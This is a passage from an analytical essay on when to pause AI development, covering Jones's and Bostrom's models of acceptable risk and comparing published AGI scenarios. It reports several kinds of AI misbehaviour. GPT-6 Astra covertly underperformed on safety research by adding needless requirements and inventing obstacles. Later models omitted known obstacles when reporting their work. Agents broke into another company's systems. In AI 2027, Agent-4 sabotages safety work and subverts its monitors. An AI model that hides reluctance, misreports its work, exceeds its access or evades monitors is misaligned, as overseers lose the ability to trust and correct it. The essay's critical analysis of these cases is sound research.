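However, society may respond to safer AI by using it for longer, so the final chance of survival doesn't always rise. With logarithmic utility and the third row's figures, the best choice would be to use AI for 280 years. People would become more than a million times as rich, and the chance of survival would fall to 50%. This result seems a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility at such levels of wealth.

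### Longer lives, future generations and safety research

In the simple model, wealth is the only benefit, but AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept for faster growth. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10% instead of 2%, the limit is 4.9%. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to 29%, because extra years of life offset the risk of death directly, whereas extra wealth soon adds little. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would raise the limit only to 7.1% if life expectancy stayed the same.

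Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For the AI that brings infinite wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that society values. But if the AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That figure depends partly on a constant birth rate, which makes a longer-lived population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones gets 50%. Both results treat a larger population as better in proportion to its size, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than an equal individual risk of death. Someone who rejects that view of population or shares that view of extinction should accept much less risk.

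Jones also leaves out safety research, which could make it worth waiting until the risk falls. Houlden's (2024) *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends the model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

Waiting also has dangers. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligent AI might protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with other extinction risks.

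### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes both safety research and longer lives, but considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as

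(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The sum of life-years that gives the 97% figure would also favor a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Few people would accept that plan, so the sum leaves out something they care about.

Waiting is usually better than either extreme. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and let safety research reduce it at a continuous rate r. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards, the best waiting time is

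t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
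| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Research reduces risk proportionally, so 10% progress in a year lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

These waiting times are sensitive to the assumed death rate. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But he also notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Real death rates are low at first and rise as people age, so a constant rate exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. With a death rate of 1%, the same formula gives a wait of nearly nine years instead of eight months.

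Counting future generations would lengthen the wait further. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose the aim is humanity's long-term survival, other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait would be 29 years. Whether the best wait is months or decades therefore depends heavily on whose interests count.

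Even people alive today have different interests in when advanced AI is launched. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. A limit that delays the launch may suit a healthy 30-year-old but deprive an 80-year-old of the only chance of a cure.

### When a pause would help most

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He proposes moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Safety tests would help determine when to end the pause, much as evidence about construction zones is supposed to determine when Waymo's cars return to freeways. In his simulation, however, the tests are much better at identifying extremely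 dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

This strategy assumes developers can contain an AGI while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, so the period before deployment may already be dangerous. A developer with a lead of only a few months would also struggle to pause for years. Developers may therefore need to limit agents' permissions inside laboratories and reach agreements with each other before the pause begins.

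Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one. It could drive work into secret or military projects, or let chips and algorithms keep improving so that AI makes a dangerous leap when the pause ends. It could also become permanent. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading fits the advice to reach AGI quickly better than the advice to pause once it exists.

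### Whether developers would use the time well

OpenAI has shown one good use for a short pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the largest of them on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. But this work mostly addressed known weaknesses with existing methods. Making far more capable systems safe will take new research, and AI agents already do some of that work.

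At least one model has done safety research badly without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and described obstacles that didn't exist. Researchers first noticed this on August 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

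OpenAI tested the pattern with pairs of coding tasks. Both versions had the same technical content, but researchers changed the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially as well on both.

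Open refusals explain little of the difference. Without them, the gap was still 5 percentage points, and it was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed cases where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the doubts led to poorer work but doesn't prove it, because the remaining tasks may have differed in other ways.

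The simplest explanation is excessive caution. Some safety research, such as training a model to evade its monitors, looks harmful out of context. Telling Astra to be careful also widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that Astra's reasoning didn't reveal. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In certain tests, one of the automated graders had scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full effort, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap.

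Even well-meant reluctance to help is a problem if the model hides it. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda's objection that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. A researcher who doesn't know that Astra held back may conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, since most of the gap in the experiment remained even when Astra's reasoning contained no such decision.

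Bostrom's formula illustrates how slower safety research could increase the risk at launch. If the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19%. If research became less effective in the same proportion as Astra's work, the yearly reduction would be 6.25%. The best wait would barely change, at 9.5 years, but the risk at launch would be 27%. The experiment measured one kind of coding task, so it doesn't establish how much safety research would slow down. Researchers can also switch models once they notice a problem.

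They may not notice, however. OpenAI's monitors did not flag as misaligned most of the sessions that first worried its researchers. The company's next models did not clearly fix the wider problem of honest reporting either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as saying that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If agents like these do the safety research during a pause, people will have to spend some of the added time repeating experiments and checking reported failures.

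## What the published scenarios show

Whether anyone pauses, and how they use the time, depends on a chain of decisions by companies, governments and perhaps AI systems themselves. A scenario is a detailed story about one such chain. In most published scenarios, somebody decides how much an AI system may do alone. Comparing these decisions helps show what the scenarios' authors think a limit would achieve.

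### How people make scenarios

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main ways of looking ahead for RAND, a research organization. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers had to correct some citations to papers that did not exist.)

In an expert narrative, a few people write out one future month by month. This forces them to supply details that an abstract argument can leave out, such as who would notice a misbehaving system and whom they would tell. Added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

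A scenario grid starts from open questions instead of a plot, so two questions with two answers each give four futures. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), arranges its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. The scenarios themselves come from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations its staff judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and ended up with five scenarios that have two endings each. It left out the possibility that anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of CFG's endings in which openness goes badly is therefore not an estimate of how often it would.

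In a wargame, people play governments and companies and react to one another. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which the players' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A wargame can show how officials might behave under pressure, but it is poor evidence about AI, because the organizers have to decide what the AI can do.

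Quantitative forecasts give dates or probabilities that people can later score, but they are very sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would match or beat people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labor at 2116. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift toward earlier dates a robust signal and any particular date a weak one. In an older analysis of 95 predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

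They also point out that a probability alone is of little use to someone choosing a policy, who needs to know how the choice would change that probability. A narrative with two endings at least addresses that question, since everything is the same until the decision. But the difference between the endings still comes from the authors' judgment.

### A committee decides whether to keep using an AI

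The best-known narrative is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher and four co-authors. It draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI model to help build the next. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

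An older model then finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. A whistleblower tells the press, and a new Oversight Committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The leading Chinese developer is two months behind. At the current pace of a year of ordinary progress each week, that lead is worth more than eight years of ordinary progress, so a pause would seem to give up a great deal.

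In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 earns more autonomy by being useful. In mid-2028, it still formally needs permission for high-level decisions, and older models still monitor it. But officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the monitoring. It later strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030.

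In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can check. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. It then builds a new model that is easier to oversee because it reasons in English. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* quotes a passage from the scenario in which AI still does most of the intellectual work and all of the coding, while people read and argue about the reports and safety cases.

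AI does most of the AI research in both endings. The endings differ in whether people can follow its reasoning and are willing to stop using a model they distrust. The race ending would also have satisfied a rule that required only human approval.

The slowdown ending has several weak points. *AI 202X* quotes a note in which Kokotajlo and colleagues call their technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) questions whether Agent-4 would let people shut it down without a fight, and describes a world where two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. Even if everything works, the committee controls the most powerful technology in the world. Its members discuss whether they need safeguards against themselves, and whether the AI should serve all humans or only Americans. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later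 work, describe the outcomes of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### Two governments agree to wait

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both outcomes. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

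In the Plan A scenario, governments decide about AI autonomy years in advance, and their decision covers the whole process of AI improving AI. So no committee has to judge a single suspicious model while a rival catches up. *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin" because the American government in the story has no control over events while the race continues.

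The delay would not stop growth. One reader of the announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person becomes about 200 times as wealthy during the 2030s, or roughly 70% growth a year. In a longer comment, a reader questions the politics, because the plan seems to assume that American leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028 but leave the AI companies in private hands. A government that believed superintelligence was near might well take the companies over. That could make a treaty easier to enforce, but it would concentrate power that the plan is supposed to spread.

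### Developers withhold agency

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, published two scenarios in 2025 to widen a debate that it thought focused too much on AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them from interviews and feedback, with 13 named contributors for each.

In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems with limited agency that provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots, and pay dividends to citizens. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred this future, "at least for the near term". A commenter found that surprising, since only one of 39 people in an online survey had voted to ban AI agents. The project replied that most of the experts saw Tool AI as an interim stage that would leave people free to develop AGI later. The scenario therefore depends on developers deciding every year to keep limiting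 agency, even as agents would become more profitable to build.

The other pathway is called d/acc, for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration. It has no central limit on autonomy. Communities instead use technology to make themselves harder to harm, for example with local power systems that keep running when the main grid fails. In this scenario, rich communities could afford more of this protection than poor ones.

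CFG's Plateau scenario challenges both ideas. In one ending, "Decentralised mayhem", a company called OmniAI lets anyone download a strong new model but withholds the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon write their own. OmniAI has also made the model hard to retrain for malicious purposes, but this protection lasts only until December 2027. Criminals then use altered copies to attack businesses and local governments. If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, then publishing a model lets anyone who downloads it make that choice.

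Plateau's other ending, "A bright winter", needs no such safeguard. A huge training run produces only modest gains, investors leave, and people have time to get used to cheap, fairly narrow tools.

In CFG's Big AI scenario, a few companies sell agents that still need human oversight only because they are not fully reliable, so better agents would remove the reason to keep people involved. In one ending, even governments can't challenge the companies.

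None of CFG's nine questions is about how much autonomy people allow AI systems. The two closest are whether AI is able to triple the speed of AI research, even if nobody uses it that way, and whether at least 20 countries or regions agree to restrict the most advanced models. A laboratory that had an AI capable of this speedup but chose to keep people in its research would be hard to place in this scheme.

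### People keep or give up the choice of research direction

Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026. In the first, progress stalls and today's AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it has not yet seen any of its measures level off. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading toward this future. In the third, AI designs its own successors and people mostly check the work.

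Keeping people in charge of research directions puts a ceiling on speed, through what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast. If the steps happen one after another, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

With h at 5% and k at 100, research goes about 17 times as fast. If AI took no time, it would still go only 20 times as fast. Reaching the 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* would require people's share to fall below 2%. A company could lower that share by handing more decisions to AI or by having people make decisions much faster, and either would weaken human control.

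Anthropic says the outcome depends partly on what people choose, but treats the move to full self-improvement as depending mainly on whether AI acquires good research judgment. A company could keep people in charge of the research direction even after AI became better at choosing it. Doing so would slow the company's research, which is why Anthropic wants any slowdown to include its competitors.

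Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment once AI builds its own successors. The models might solve alignment or be wise enough to stop building successors. Or the occasional misbehavior of today's models might grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

### Institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society slowly even if its capabilities grew fast, because companies have to reorganize, regulators have to approve new uses, and somebody has to accept liability. Sarma and colleagues give the example of electricity, which didn't raise productivity across American manufacturing until two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

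In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and METR's recent tests support this. They prioritize reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

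In this view, thousands of organizations decide separately how much autonomy to give their AI systems, as the billing company does when it chooses whether its agent must wait for approval. There is no special ceiling on autonomy, but many organizations will be cautious because they bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

The review by Sarma and colleagues contains evidence on both sides. Danish labor statistics showed almost no effect from AI through early 2024. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. On the other side, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and unlike electricity, very capable AI systems might help organizations adopt them.

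The argument is much weaker inside an AI laboratory. A hospital needs regulators and insurers to agree before it lets an agent prescribe drugs, but a laboratory can put an agent to work on the next model the same day. Sarma and colleagues note that progress could then be fast inside laboratories while outsiders see little change.

### The scenarios compared

The entries for weakest assumption are judgments based on the evidence so far, and not always ones that the scenario's authors would accept.

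| Scenario and author | Method | Limit on autonomy | Who enforces it | Speed | Who holds power | Benefits | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, *AI 2027* | Narrative, wargames, forecasts | Approval and monitoring, increasingly in name only | Oversight Committee | Superintelligence in late 2027 | AI | Cures and wealth, then extinction | AI deceives nearly everyone for years |
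| Slowdown, *AI 2027* | Same | Readable reasoning; distrusted model withdrawn | Oversight Committee | Still fast | The committee | Advanced AI under human control | Alignment succeeds quickly |
| Plan A, AI Futures Project | Narrative as recommendation | No runaway AI research | United States and China | Superintelligence in 2040 | Spread widely | Average wealth up about 200-fold in a decade | Leaders agree in time |
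| Tool AI, Foresight Institute | Narrative from interviews | Little agency | Developers | AGI comes later, if at all | Citizens own a share through public funds | Many of those expected from AGI | Competitors also hold back |
| d/acc, Foresight Institute | Same | No central limit | Nobody centrally | Many separate advances | Local communities | Resilience | Defense keeps up with attack |
| Plateau, CFG | Grid of nine questions | Agent software withheld in one ending | One developer, briefly | Stalls from 2026, with a late jump in one ending | Many developers | Cheap, local tools | Lack of data stops progress |
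| Big AI, CFG | Same | Oversight of unreliable agents | Companies | Gradual | A few companies | Higher productivity | Agents go on needing people |
| Stall, Anthropic | Company data and judgment | None beyond today's | Existing institutions | Stops near today's level | Governments have time to adapt | Small companies do much more | Progress levels off soon |
| Compounding gains, Anthropic | Same | People choose directions and judge results | Laboratories | Fast, but limited by people | Organizations that use AI well | 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more | People can still judge the work |
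| Full self-improvement, Anthropic | Same | People only check | Laboratories | Set by computing power | People or AI, depending on alignment | Faster science | Checking keeps up |
| Normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor | Argument from history | No special ceiling | Each organization and its regulators | Fast capabilities, slow effects | Existing institutions | Gradual | Institutions also slow laboratories |

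Only Plan A has an enforcer outside the developer's country. In most of the other scenarios, whoever enforces the limit would gain from relaxing it.

### Predictions and events

*AI 2027* is the easiest scenario to check because it gives dates. It predicted that coding agents would transform AI companies by early 2026, and Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new production code by May. It put China about six months behind in mid-2026, with 12% of the world's AI computing power. Estimates from ChinaTalk and The Korea Times put the lag at six to seven months and the share at about 15%.

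Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast of AI's effect on research has also held up fairly well. It covers only progress in algorithms, which they treat as half of all AI progress, the other half being added computing power. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast, total progress speeds up by a factor of (m + 1)/2. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed by autumn 2026. If AI caused all of that, m would be 3, a level that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027 in the scenario. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to values of m between 1.6 and 5, so reality could be up to about a year behind the scenario or several months ahead.

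*AI 2027* was wrong about how close the race would be and when people in power would consider slowing down. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the real lead has changed hands every few weeks. Nobody in power in the scenario seriously considers slowing down until late 2027, but the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. By then, the American and Chinese governments had also opened a channel for reporting AI incidents.

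The scenario's account of misbehaving AI came partly true, but for different reasons. Agent-4 deliberately does poor safety research to protect itself. GPT-6 Astra also did worse on safety research without saying so, a year earlier than in the story, but most likely because it was too cautious. Agent-4 hides its intentions and never tries to break out, whereas OpenAI's real agents broke into another company's systems and left messages about it. Such clumsy misbehavior gives people more warning than they get in the race ending, but the warning only helps if someone acts on it.

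In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress slows through 2026 for lack of data and money. CFG did not offer this as a prediction, and it has not matched events so far, as the length of tasks that AI can finish has been doubling every few months. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI makes the whole process three times as fast, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

Sarma and colleagues suggested that people should reconsider longer forecasts if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened, but the longest tasks that models can finish are now about a week long and, at the recent rate of growth, would reach two weeks early in 2027.

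The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes him as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before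 2028.

Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the new forecast fits the recent acceleration better than the old one did. But it rests mainly on an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. A government that had timed its rules to the group's forecasts would have changed its schedule twice in under two years, which is a reason to tie rules to what AI systems can do, or to how much research they do, instead of to a year.

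### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many differences between the scenarios are about facts. Plateau and *AI 2027* disagree on whether more computing power and data will keep producing better AI. *AI 2027* and the normal technology view differ on whether automated research leads to superintelligence, and on how fast organizations adopt what laboratories produce. The d/acc pathway and "Decentralised mayhem" differ on whether defenders can keep up once everyone has strong AI. Evidence could settle each of these disagreements, although Sarma and colleagues warn that it may arrive too late to act on.

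Other differences would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Suppose everyone agrees that Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, and that an earlier, safe superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay, roughly 8% of the world's population. Someone who counts only people alive today, and counts each death equally, should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept it for a much smaller reduction. Fewer people would actually die during the delay, because Plan A still allows a great deal of medical progress.

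People also fear different abuses of power. A supporter of d/acc may accept more cybercrime so that no company or government controls the strongest AI, while a supporter of Plan A accepts strong governments to prevent a runaway system. Both could learn from better forecasts how large each danger is, but they would still have to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

The experts behind the Tool AI pathway may have a hidden disagreement of this kind. They largely agree on tools for now, but some may want agents as soon as they are safe, while others may prefer that people keep making the important decisions even if AI would decide better. The two groups can support the same limit for years, but they would split once someone produced good evidence that the agents were safe.
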